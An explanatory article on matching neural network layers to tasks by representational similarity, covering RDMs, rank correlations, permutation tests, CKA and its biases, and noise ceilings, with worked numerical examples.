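# Matching neural network layers to task-trained networks by representational similarity

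## What does it mean to match a layer to a task?

Matching a layer to a task is a way to find out what that layer of a neural network does. A researcher feeds the network a set of inputs, such as photographs, and records how the layer responds to each. The researcher then feeds the same inputs to several other networks, each trained on one known task, such as detecting edges or estimating distances. If photographs that produce similar responses in the layer also tend to produce similar responses in the distance-estimating network, more so than in the others, that is evidence that the layer serves something like distance estimation. Neuroscientists developed the comparison to study the brain, with a region of cortex in place of the layer, and machine-learning researchers adopted it for artificial networks.

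The *target layer* is the layer or brain region whose function we want to identify. A *candidate task* is a task that the target layer might serve. A *reference network* is a network trained on one candidate task and used as the standard of comparison for that task.

### Layers, activations and representations

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which takes the numbers produced by the previous layer and computes new ones. The numbers a layer outputs for one input are its *activations*, and each position in that list of numbers is a unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the *representation* of a layer as a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. For example, 500 photographs and a layer of 2,000 units give a table with 500 rows and 2,000 columns. The representation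 therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the layer.

We can't tell whether two layers have similar representations by comparing their tables column by column if the layers differ in size, as they often do even within one network. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network that Alain and Bengio (2016) studied layer by layer in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, has a middle block that outputs 14 × 14 × 1,024 numbers per image (200,704 in all) and a last block that outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 (100,352).

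Comparing layers unit by unit would not work even if they were the same size, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Alain and Bengio point out that units in the same position may have entirely different roles in two separately trained copies of one model.

The way around this is to stop looking at units and ask which inputs produce similar activations. Take an invented case with three photographs and two small layers:

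| Photograph | Layer A (2 units) | Layer B (3 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1 | 5, 1 | 0, 3, 7 |
| Kitchen 2 | 5, 2 | 0, 3, 6 |
| Street | 0, 9 | 8, 1, 0 |

If each row is treated as a point in space, the straight-line distances between the points follow a similar pattern in both layers, even though no column of A matches a column of B. In layer A, the two kitchens are 1.0 apart, Kitchen 1 is 9.4 from the street, and Kitchen 2 is 8.6 from the street. In layer B, the same three distances are 1.0, 10.8 and 10.2. In both layers, the kitchens are close together and far from the street, and Kitchen 1 is farther from the street than Kitchen 2.

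A *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM) is a table of such distances, one for each pair of inputs. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems by comparing their RDMs. The size of an RDM depends only on the number of inputs. Three photographs make three pairs and 500 make 124,750, whether the layer has two units or two hundred thousand. Comparing RDMs removes the need to say which unit of one system corresponds to which unit of another. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) call this the "representational dissimilarity trick" in *Representational geometry*.

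The distances between inputs in a layer's representation reflect what later stages need. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that when a set of inputs clusters together, later stages can easily group them and ignore the differences between them. A network that names types of room therefore benefits from a layer in which all kitchens lie close together, whatever their shape. That arrangement doesn't help a network that estimates physical distances, which would do better with a layer that keeps deep rooms apart from shallow ones.

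### From similarity to function

The inference from a match to a function has three steps:

1. Training a network on a task shapes its representations.
2. Related tasks shape similar representations, and unrelated tasks shape less similar ones.
3. So the reference network most similar to the target layer suggests what the target layer does: that network's task, or one related to it.

Kshitij Dwivedi makes this argument about both brain regions and network layers in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding how visual information is represented in humans and machines* (2022). He started from earlier findings in neuroscience. Networks trained to recognize objects predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which has a role in object categorization, better than networks with random weights did. Networks trained to recognize actions predicted activity well in the dorsal regions, which belong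 to a different visual pathway. Dwivedi attributed these good predictions to a similarity between the network's task and the region's.

The argument starts from premises about how tasks shape representations, then infers a task from a representation, much as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. A match is therefore weak evidence of a layer's task if unrelated tasks, or factors other than tasks, often produce similar representations. Ranking several reference networks gives some protection against causes common to all of them, since these should raise all their scores, but not against a cause that favors one reference network over the rest.

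Each of the steps can fail. Training does not account for everything in a representation. Alain and Bengio took a small network for recognizing handwritten digits and, before any training, fitted simple classifiers to its layers. A classifier on the raw input made about 8% errors, and using the untrained layers reduced this to 2%. Even with random weights, the network's design had already arranged the digits in a useful way. Two networks can therefore resemble each other for reasons other than what they learned, so it is sensible to include a network with random weights among the references as a baseline, as Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021) did in *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*.

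Tasks and representations are also less closely linked than the argument requires. Klabunde and colleagues note that similar outputs can come from different representations and that seemingly similar representations can lead to different outputs. For example, if one unit's activations are multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights on that unit are divided by ten, the network's output stays the same, but the distances between the layer's representations of different inputs change, perhaps a great deal. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works this out for deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers only take weighted sums. In these networks, a change in one layer can cancel a change in the next, and later layers can change the network's function entirely while the hidden layer's representation stays the same. Networks in practical use are not linear, and ordinary training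 may not reach all these solutions, but the mathematics does not require two networks with the same task to arrange their inputs in the same way.

The match also depends on which reference networks are compared. One of them will always match best, even if none was trained on the target layer's real task. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the brain regions that several of their reference networks predicted jointly may perform a related function for which they had no network.

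The reference networks may also differ in ways other than their tasks. Dwivedi and colleagues name four factors that determine what a network learns: its architecture, its training data, its learning mechanism and the function it has to perform. If the edge detector had one architecture and the distance estimator another, the ranking could reflect the architectures. A fair comparison needs a family of networks that differ only in their task. Building one takes substantial resources, but computer-vision researchers did so in 2018 for another purpose.

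### Where the method and its reference networks came from

RSA is older than that family of networks. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Neuroscientists wanted to test computational models against measured brain activity, but nobody could say which unit of a model corresponded to which recorded cell or voxel (the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures as one point). They had the same problem when comparing one person's brain with another's, or human brains with monkey brains. RDMs let them make all of these comparisons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the method by relating brain activity in early visual cortex and in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, to models of widely varying complexity.

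Dwivedi traces the mathematical idea to the 1970s, when Escoufier and colleagues proposed a coefficient for the similarity of two sets of measurements. That coefficient inspired centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that Kornblith and colleagues later introduced to compare neural network layers.

Most of the neuroscience that followed used networks to find the best predictor of a brain region. Using them to name the region's function requires a set of networks with different, known tasks, and *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) became useful for this. Its original purpose was to find out which visual tasks help with which others in transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is reused to learn another from little data.

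For this they assembled about 4 million photographs of indoor scenes from some 600 buildings, with a label for each of 26 tasks on every photograph. They had aligned the photographs with three-dimensional models of the buildings, so a computer could calculate many of the labels, such as the distance to each surface. For others, such as the type of scene, existing networks supplied the labels, and a user study put the error rate of those below 7%. (All the reference networks thus saw the same photographs, but some of them learned in part from other networks that had trained elsewhere.)

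Zamir and colleagues then trained one network per task. In each network, an *encoder* turns the photograph into a representation, and a task-specific *decoder* produces the answer from that representation. The encoder has the same design for every task, a ResNet-50 without pooling (the step that would average neighboring positions together). The decoders have to differ because some tasks require a value at every pixel, which takes a decoder of 15 layers, while others require only a few numbers, which takes two or three. The training settings were the same for every task.

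To see which tasks are related, Zamir and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small readout on top of it for each of the other tasks. A readout that does well from little data means that the encoder already holds what the new task needs in an accessible form. They trained about 3,000 of these readouts, which took 47,886 hours of GPU time. Clustering the tasks by how well their encoders served other tasks gave four groups:

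| Group | What the network has to work out | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2D | Properties of the flat image | Edge detection, removing noise, 2D segmentation |
| 3D | The shape and position of surfaces | Surface normals (the direction each surface faces), occlusion edges (where a near object hides a farther one), curvature |
| Geometric | A few numbers that describe the space | Vanishing points, room layout |
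| Semantic | What things are | Object classification, scene classification, semantic segmentation (a category for every pixel) |

Studies that reuse the networks often divide the tasks into only three groups, 2D, 3D and semantic, as Dwivedi and colleagues do. The grouping matters for the chain of inference because it is based on transfer, not RDMs, and so provides an independent way to check whether related tasks yield similar representations. However, Zamir and colleagues stress that their 26 tasks are a sample from a much denser space of possible tasks, and that their results are in principle specific to the model and the data.

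A year later, Dwivedi and Roig (2019) checked this in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*. They compared the RDMs of 20 Taskonomy encoders on 500 photographs, without training anything on top, and found clusters much like those from transfer. They describe this as the first use of RSA to find the relationship between tasks, but note that others had already applied RSA to artificial networks, once to train one network to imitate another and once to compare networks that differed only in their *seed*, the random starting point of training. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the method as orders of magnitude faster than the transfer approach.

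Dwivedi and Roig took their representations from the end of the encoder, where the last layer compresses 2,048 channels into 8. They reason that any difference between two representations can only come from the task, because the photographs and the architecture up to that point are the same for every task. They don't account for the random seed, which can change a representation even when the task stays the same.

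### How a match differs from a linear probe

Linear probes are a more common tool for studying what a layer represents. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the name, train a simple classifier on the activations of one layer, leave the network itself unchanged, and measure how well the classifier predicts a label. They use a probe to test whether there is "any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model". Probes are still widely used. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, uses them to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a network's representation of it with high accuracy. Matching a layer to a reference network instead tests whether the layer as a whole has the organization that training on the task produces. Imagine a layer of 100 equally active units, 99 of which vary with the type of room while one tracks distance.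 A probe for distance succeeds by putting all its weight on that single unit. The layer's RDM depends on all 100 units, so it resembles the RDM of a network that classifies rooms, and the distance-estimating network scores low. A probe can also succeed on a layer that has not been trained for any task, as happened in the digit experiment. Matching requires a whole trained network for every candidate task, while a probe requires only labels for the inputs.

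## How is the similarity between two layers computed?

The RSA calculation is short enough to do by hand for four images, but every stage requires a choice, and these choices can change which reference network ranks as most similar.

### From images to an RDM

The researcher chooses a set of images and feeds them to every network in the same order. Dwivedi and Roig drew 500 images at random from the Taskonomy training photographs. The choice matters because an RDM can only show distinctions that the images contain.

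The researcher then records the target layer's activations for each image as one list of numbers. For each pair of images, the RDM entry is 1 minus Pearson's correlation coefficient between the two lists. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, so the entries range from 0 (the same pattern of high and low activations) to 2 (opposite patterns), with 1 for unrelated patterns.

The three-unit layer from the earlier example outputs 0, 3, 7 for Kitchen 1, 0, 3, 6 for Kitchen 2 and 8, 1, 0 for the street. Subtracting each image's mean gives −3.33, −0.33, 3.67 for Kitchen 1 and 5, −2, −3 for the street. Multiplying these two lists position by position and adding the products gives −27. The length of each list (the square root of its summed squares) is 4.97 for Kitchen 1 and 6.16 for the street. Dividing −27 by the product of the lengths gives a correlation of −0.88 and therefore a dissimilarity of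 1.88. The same steps give a dissimilarity of 1.92 for Kitchen 2 and the street, and 0.003 for the two kitchens.

Kitchen 1 was farther from the street than Kitchen 2 was when measured by straight-line distance, but Kitchen 2 is slightly farther when measured by correlation. Correlation depends only on the pattern of activations, not on their overall strength. If brightening a photograph doubled every activation, its correlations with the other photographs would stay the same, but its distances from them would change.

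An RDM is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself, so the researcher keeps only the triangle on one side of the diagonal. For n images, the triangle has n(n−1)/2 entries, which is 6 for 4 images and 1,225 for 50.

### Comparing two RDMs

Suppose photographs 1 and 2 show kitchens, while 3 and 4 show bedrooms. Photographs 1 and 3 are cluttered, while 2 and 4 are plain. The target layer's function is unknown. One reference network was trained to classify scenes and the other to detect edges. The table gives invented dissimilarities, with each value's rank within its column in brackets.

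| Pair | Target layer | Scene network | Edge network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.10 (1) | 0.15 (2) | 0.60 (4) |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 (4) | 0.75 (3) | 0.20 (1) |
| 1 and 4 | 0.90 (6) | 0.95 (6) | 0.70 (5) |
| 2 and 3 | 0.70 (3) | 0.80 (4) | 0.50 (3) |
| 2 and 4 | 0.85 (5) | 0.90 (5) | 0.30 (2) |
| 3 and 4 | 0.20 (2) | 0.10 (1) | 0.90 (6) |

Dwivedi and Roig compare two such columns by Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

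r = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. For the scene network, the differences are −1, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, and r = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. For the edge network, the squares add up to 44, and r = 1 − 264/210 = −0.26. The target layer groups the photographs by room, as the scene network does, whereas the edge network groups them by clutter.

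Because the comparison uses ranks, the similarity can be high even if the two networks' dissimilarities are on different scales, as long as the pairs fall in a similar order.

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines RSA but leaves open how to compare two images within a layer and how to compare the resulting RDMs, and researchers differ on both. With Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's, the scene network would score 0.98 and the edge network −0.57. With Kendall's, which counts how many pairs of entries are in the same order in both RDMs, they would score 0.73 and −0.20. The scene network scores higher each time, but the same two RDMs can score 0.73 in one study and 0.98 in another.

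### Could the score be due to chance?

Researchers often test a score by shuffling one of the RDMs many times and counting how often the shuffled version scores at least as high as the real one. Whether this test is valid depends on what they shuffle.

Shuffling the six entries of the scene network's column gives 720 possible orders. Twelve of them score at least 0.89 against the target, so the p-value is 12/720, or 0.017. However, this test treats the six entries as independent, and they are not, because each photograph contributes to three of them. If photograph 1 were unusually dark, all three of its dissimilarities might shift together in both networks.

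The valid test shuffles the images by reordering the rows and columns of one RDM together, which is equivalent to mixing up the labels on the photographs. Four photographs have 24 possible orders, and two of them, the real order and the one that swaps the two kitchens, score at least 0.89. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so a result that looked significant at the usual 0.05 level no longer is. With four images, a result can reach that level only if no other order scores as high as the real one, which gives the lowest possible p-value of 1/24, or 0.042.

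The error gets worse as the image set grows. With 500 images, each image appears in 499 of the 124,750 pairs, but a test that treated all the pairs as independent would find a correlation of 0.01 highly significant (p < 0.001). There are too many possible orders of 500 images to try them all, so researchers use a random sample of several thousand.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use the same operation as a control. They shuffle the images in the brain data, so that brain responses and network activations no longer correspond to the same images, and check whether the score falls to zero.

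Several reference networks may match the layer better than chance. To compare two of them, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which estimates how much the difference between their scores would vary with other images of the same kind. From 500 images, the researcher draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes both networks' scores and takes the difference. The researcher repeats this at least a thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the differences as an interval. If the interval includes zero, the data don't establish which network is closer. Here too, the researcher should resample images rather than pairs, and should leave out any pair that consists of the same image twice, because its dissimilarity is zero in every network.

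### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use CKA instead of RSA. Let X be one layer's representation (images in rows, units in columns), after subtracting each unit's mean over the images. Let Y be the same for the other layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

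where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how far one unit of X and one unit of Y rise and fall together over the images. The numerator therefore adds up the squares of this shared variation over every pair of units, and the denominator scales the result so that a layer scores 1 with itself.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator also equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of similarities between images. CKA can therefore compare layers of different sizes, as RSA can. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between these two tables, with a smaller angle giving a higher score. Linear CKA is identical to the coefficient of Escoufier and colleagues. Kornblith and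 colleagues also tried a nonlinear version, which can give more weight to small distances, and found similar results in most experiments.

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number does not change its CKA score, and neither does rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, which includes reordering the units. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. This was a deliberate change from older measures such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for directions in the two layers along which activations correlate most strongly. Those measures are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including stretching.

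The older position is defensible because the next layer's weights can undo a stretch. Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against it. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are images, stretches and rotations can generally turn any arrangement of the images into any other. A measure that disregards them therefore gives every such layer the same score, which makes it useless for a layer of 2,000 units and 500 images. Second, scale carries information, because networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most.

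### How CKA relates to RSA

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that the two methods are largely the same once RSA includes a centering step. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, sets out the key relation. If K is a layer's table of dot products between images, the squared distance between images i and j is

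D(i,j) = K(i,i) + K(j,j) − 2K(i,j)

The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column. Centering the table, so that every row and column sums to zero, removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centered K. The −2 cancels when the score is a cosine, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries divided by the product of the two tables' lengths. Linear CKA is therefore RSA with squared distances, centered tables and a cosine score. This result doesn't cover RSA with Spearman's correlation, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyze.

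The equivalence makes it possible to calculate CKA for the four photographs, because 1 minus Pearson's correlation is half the squared distance between two patterns, once we shift each to a mean of zero and scale it to a length of one. For layers rescaled in this way, the RDMs above give these scores:

| Comparison with the target | Scene network | Edge network |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.89 | −0.26 |
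| Pearson | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| Cosine without centering | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA (cosine with centering) | 0.99 | 0.22 |

Without centering, the edge network scores 0.70 although it arranges the photographs quite differently from the target. Dissimilarities are never negative, so any two uncentered RDMs point in a broadly similar direction. Williams gives a more extreme example, in which the CKA between two layers' responses to three images is 0 but the uncentered cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. He leaves open whether centering is always desirable, but notes that the equivalence lets researchers apply the statistical methods developed for RSA to CKA.

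CKA can also be interpreted as comparing what a later stage could read from each layer. Williams and coauthors (2024) showed that it measures the average alignment between the best linear readouts from the two layers.

### Bias when images are few and units many

Linear CKA can be badly inflated in small samples. Murphy and colleagues compared two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 1,024 rows to stand for images. They gave one table 1,024 columns and varied the other from 10 columns to 250,000. CKA rose toward its maximum as the number of columns increased, even though the tables had nothing in common.

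They quote an approximation for the score that two unrelated random layers will get, with N images and with P₁ and P₂ units:

expected CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N+1)P₁)(P₂² + (N+1)P₂))

With 500 images and 2,000 units in each layer, the formula gives 0.80. The bias can also distort a ranking. If a target layer has 2,000 units, an unrelated reference layer of 100 units will score about 0.36 and an equally unrelated one of 10,000 units about 0.87. Taskonomy's encoders all have the same design, so differences in layer size don't distort their ranking, but they can when a researcher compares a target with successive layers of one network. The formula assumes that units vary independently, which real units don't, so it shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

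The inflation comes largely from the diagonal of the similarity tables, where each image is compared with itself and necessarily has a large value. *Debiased* CKA drops the diagonal and adjusts the centering to match. Its scores run from −1 to 1 and average about zero for unrelated layers. In the four-photograph example, the edge network's CKA of 0.22 doesn't indicate even a weak match, because putting the photographs in random order would give 0.52 on average. Debiased CKA is −0.75 for the edge network and 1.00 for the scene network, though four images are too few for either number to mean much. RSA with Spearman's correlation doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the diagonal, and its average over all orders of the images is exactly zero.

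Murphy and colleagues then tested both versions of CKA on brain recordings. Three people had viewed 720 images in a scanner, and the authors compared regions of their visual cortex with the layers of two image-recognition networks. Ordinary CKA gave only slightly higher scores for the correct order of images than for shuffled ones, so most of the score did not depend on which image the person was seeing. Debiased CKA fell to zero for shuffled images. Only the debiased version recovered the known pattern in which early visual regions match early layers and later regions match later ones. But the debiased scores were small, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity from outside the head (MEG) they were zero even for the correct order.

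A popular estimator of similarity corrects only for the limited number of images. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that when the units are also a sample, this estimator can take arbitrarily small values even if the full representations are perfectly aligned. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) traces the biases from sampling images and units to comparisons of an image with itself or a unit with itself. Both papers offer estimators that correct for images and units together. The correction for units matters most for brain recordings, which capture a fraction of the cells in a region, whereas researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial network.

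### Changes that leave the function intact

Ideally, a measure for identifying function would not change when the network is altered in ways that don't affect what it does, but both CKA and RSA scores can change in such cases.

According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues showed that CKA is sensitive to shifting a subset of the images within a layer's activation space. They could raise or lower the score almost at will without changing the network's behavior. For example, suppose we add one unit to the target layer that is active only for photograph 4, and the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero. The network's output can't change, but as the new unit's activation grows, photograph 4 moves away from the others and comes to dominate the similarity table. The CKA between the altered layer and the original then falls from 1 toward 0.47. Spearman's correlation between the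 two sets of squared distances falls only to 0.83, because ranks limit how much a single extreme value can affect the result.

Correlation-based RDMs have a different weakness, which is that adding a constant to one unit can change them. Suppose we add 10 to the second unit of the three-unit layer for every image, and the next layer subtracts 10. The output again stays the same, and so does CKA, because it removes each unit's mean. But the dissimilarity between Kitchen 1 and the street drops from 1.88 to 0.78, and that between Kitchen 2 and the street drops from 1.92 to 0.69, so Kitchen 1 is now farther from the street than Kitchen 2 is. Rotating the activations can also change a correlation-based RDM, as Murphy and colleagues note, though it leaves CKA unchanged.

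*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a general analysis of how two layers can share the same essential features and still have a CKA score below 1. Scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in the score, and adding a redundant feature can introduce a new direction. These results show what is possible rather than what ordinary training produces, and an adversary trying to fool a measure has far more freedom than a network trained on a standard task. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of a different function than it may seem.

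### Which measures track behavior?

One way to choose among measures that can disagree is to check which ones give high scores to networks that behave alike. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested eight measures this way in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, using 19 vision models, some of them untrained, and 20 sets of images. They mostly took each model's second-to-last layer and trained a linear readout on it to classify the images. They then compared the models' answers, including which mistakes they made, and correlated these behavioral similarities with each measure's scores.

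| Measure | How it compares two layers | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Rotates one cloud of points onto the other and measures the remaining gap | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | Compares centered tables of image similarities | 0.66 |
| RSA | Compares RDMs, here by Kendall's rank correlation | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | Predicts one layer's units from the other's by regression | 0.30 |
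| CCA | Finds the most correlated directions | 0.22 |

The measures that preserve the overall arrangement of the images did best. Linear predictivity, which is common in neuroscience, did poorly. Bo and colleagues think it is too flexible, because it can give a high score when a trained network is used to predict the activations of an untrained one. The measures also gave different results for which models resemble each other, with an average correlation of only 0.58 between measures, compared with 0.85 for the behavioral measures.

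These results favor RSA and CKA over regression, but the three best measures may have succeeded partly because they most clearly separated trained from untrained models, an easy distinction given how differently the two behave. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only such coarse differences, and that reading out behavior in another way could change the result.

The *ReSi* benchmark is a harder test. It includes groups of ten networks that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed. Researchers compute the similarity of the networks' representations for each of the 45 pairs in a group, then check whether less similar pairs also differ more in accuracy. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) reports results for 24 existing measures. The table shows three of these measures for two language models (BERT and SmolLM2) and four image-recognition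 networks. A positive number means that less similar pairs tended to differ more in accuracy.

| Architecture | RSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| ResNet18 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| ResNet101 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| VGG11 | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| VGG19 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.03 |

RSA is the best of the 24 measures for VGG11 and the worst for VGG19, a deeper version of the same design. Some of this difference is probably noise. The 45 pairs come from just ten networks, so, like the entries of an RDM, they are not independent, and correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction could easily arise by chance. The measures are better at predicting differences in the language models' individual outputs. CKA reaches a correlation of 0.48 for BERT and 0.52 for SmolLM2, while RSA reaches 0.44 for BERT and 0.26 for SmolLM2.

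Khandaita and Gerken propose new measures that combine several layers of each network. Their version of CKA raises the correlation with accuracy to 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2. But it compares whole networks, so it can't identify what a single layer does. They also repeat the benchmark's general finding that no measure, including their own, does well in every case.

Matching a layer to a task falls somewhere between these two tests, because reference networks trained on different tasks should differ more than two copies with different seeds, but less than a trained network and an untrained one. RSA and CKA can probably distinguish a scene classifier from an edge detector. A ranking of two closely related tasks, such as two ways of estimating the shape of surfaces, is much less trustworthy if only one measure supports it.

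### What to report

To interpret a similarity score, a reader needs to know at least the number of images, the layer and its number of units, the dissimilarity used within each RDM, the coefficient used to compare RDMs and, for CKA, whether the estimate is debiased. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), for example, gives its number of images (25,000) and units (1,024 or 2,048). It explains that bias is a minor concern with so many images but uses the debiased estimator anyway, and it reports that shuffled pairs scored no more than 0.00054.

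The shuffled score should appear next to the real one for every reference network, because bias can differ between networks. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found in tests on language models that adding noise to the representations or shuffling them raised ordinary CKA, though either change should have lowered it.

The main comparison should then be repeated with a measure that works differently. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* checks debiased CKA against a measure based only on whether the two representations give each input the same nearest neighbors. Swapping Pearson's correlation for Spearman's is a weaker check, since both use the same RDMs. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated its maps of the visual cortex with both Spearman's correlation and CKA. Spearman's reproduced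 the original pattern across regions almost exactly (a correlation of 0.99). CKA agreed less closely (0.91), with higher scores in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower ones in early visual areas. Even at 0.91, a region's best match could change if two candidates had similar scores.

A ranking of candidate tasks is most useful when it includes every network's score under each measure, with bootstrap intervals for the differences between the leading networks. If the scene network leads under RSA, debiased CKA and Procrustes, and the intervals exclude zero, its lead doesn't depend on which of these measures is used. The researcher should report a tie if the order of two networks changes from one measure to another.

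## How high could the similarity score be?

A reference network that scores 0.4 against a target could be a poor match or nearly the best match possible. If the target's RDM comes from noisy measurements, even a model that arranges the images exactly as the target does will score below 1. A score of 0.4 is close to the maximum if that perfect model would score 0.45, but it leaves much of the target's arrangement unexplained if the perfect model would score 1.

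*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) analyzed EEG recordings (electrical activity measured on the scalp) of people looking at 55 street scenes in Berlin. It compared each person's RDM with the RDMs of 16 descriptions of the images, most of them from trained networks. A layer of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled photographs, matched best, with an average correlation of 0.098. The people's RDMs agreed so weakly with one another that even a perfect model might have scored only about 0.19, roughly twice DINOv2's score.

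Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, define the *noise ceiling* as the score we would expect the true model to reach, given the noise in the data. Nobody knows the true model, so they estimate lower and upper bounds on the ceiling from how well the subjects' RDMs agree.

### The two bounds

The lower bound is the mean correlation between each subject's RDM and the average RDM of all the other subjects. The upper bound uses the same calculation, except that the average includes the subject's own RDM.

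The upper bound is a hard limit for the subjects in the study. If we shift each subject's RDM and the model's to a mean of zero and scale them to a length of one, the correlation between two RDMs is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The model's average correlation with the subjects is then the sum of the products of its entries with those of the subjects' mean RDM. Because the model's RDM has a fixed length, this sum is largest when its entries are proportional to those of the mean RDM, so no RDM can have a higher average correlation with these subjects than their mean RDM has. The argument also holds for Spearman's correlation if ranks replace the dissimilarities.

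However, the mean RDM scores so well partly because it contains each subject's own noise, which correlates with itself. The true model would not contain that noise, so the upper bound tends to be too high. The lower bound avoids this problem by comparing each subject with the average of the others, but that average still contains the other subjects' noise, which the true model would not, so the lower bound tends to be too low.

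The size of both errors is easy to calculate in an idealized case. Suppose that n subjects share the same true RDM and differ only by independent noise, so that any two of their RDMs correlate at r. The true model then correlates with each subject at √r, and the bounds are

lower = r / √((1 + (n − 2)r) / (n − 1))

upper = √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

With r = 0.25, the true ceiling is 0.50. The last column of the table gives the upper bound for RDMs that contain only noise (r = 0), where the formula reduces to 1/√n.

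| Subjects | Lower bound | True ceiling | Upper bound | Upper bound for pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 61 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The upper and lower bounds are far apart with a handful of subjects and close together with 61. Tan and Deng's data from 61 people include a pure-noise case. Just before a scene appeared on the screen, when the recordings could not contain a response to it, the upper bound was 0.128 and the lower bound was 0.000.

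For this reason, Tan and Deng report each score as a percentage of the lower bound. Dividing by a number that is probably too low makes a model look somewhat better than it is. As a check, they estimated the reliability of the group's average RDM (0.732) from the agreement between two halves of the group. They then divided DINOv2's correlation with that average (0.390) by the square root of the reliability. This gave 0.46, compared with 0.51 using the lower bound. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, a study of networks that process sound, instead plots the lower bound next to the raw scores without dividing.

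A score and its ceiling also have to be on the same scale. In the idealized case, two subjects' RDMs correlate at 0.25, but the true model correlates with each at 0.50. A researcher who took 0.25 as the highest possible correlation would conclude that a model scoring 0.4 had beaten the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found researchers making this mistake, treating the agreement between two halves of the data as a limit on the correlation when it is a limit on R². Percentages also change with the scale. DINOv2's corrected correlation of 0.46 corresponds to only 21% of the reliable variance.

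### What counts as signal

The calculation counts anything the subjects' data share as signal, even if it is unrelated to the images. The Berlin scenes were shown in two blocks, with the same scenes in each block for every subject. Any difference between the blocks, such as a change in the recording over time, could therefore make scenes from different blocks look dissimilar in everyone's data. Tan and Deng found that an RDM that encoded only each scene's block reached 78% of the lower bound, more than any network did. After they subtracted each block's average response, this RDM scored about zero and the lower bound fell from 0.281 to 0.193.

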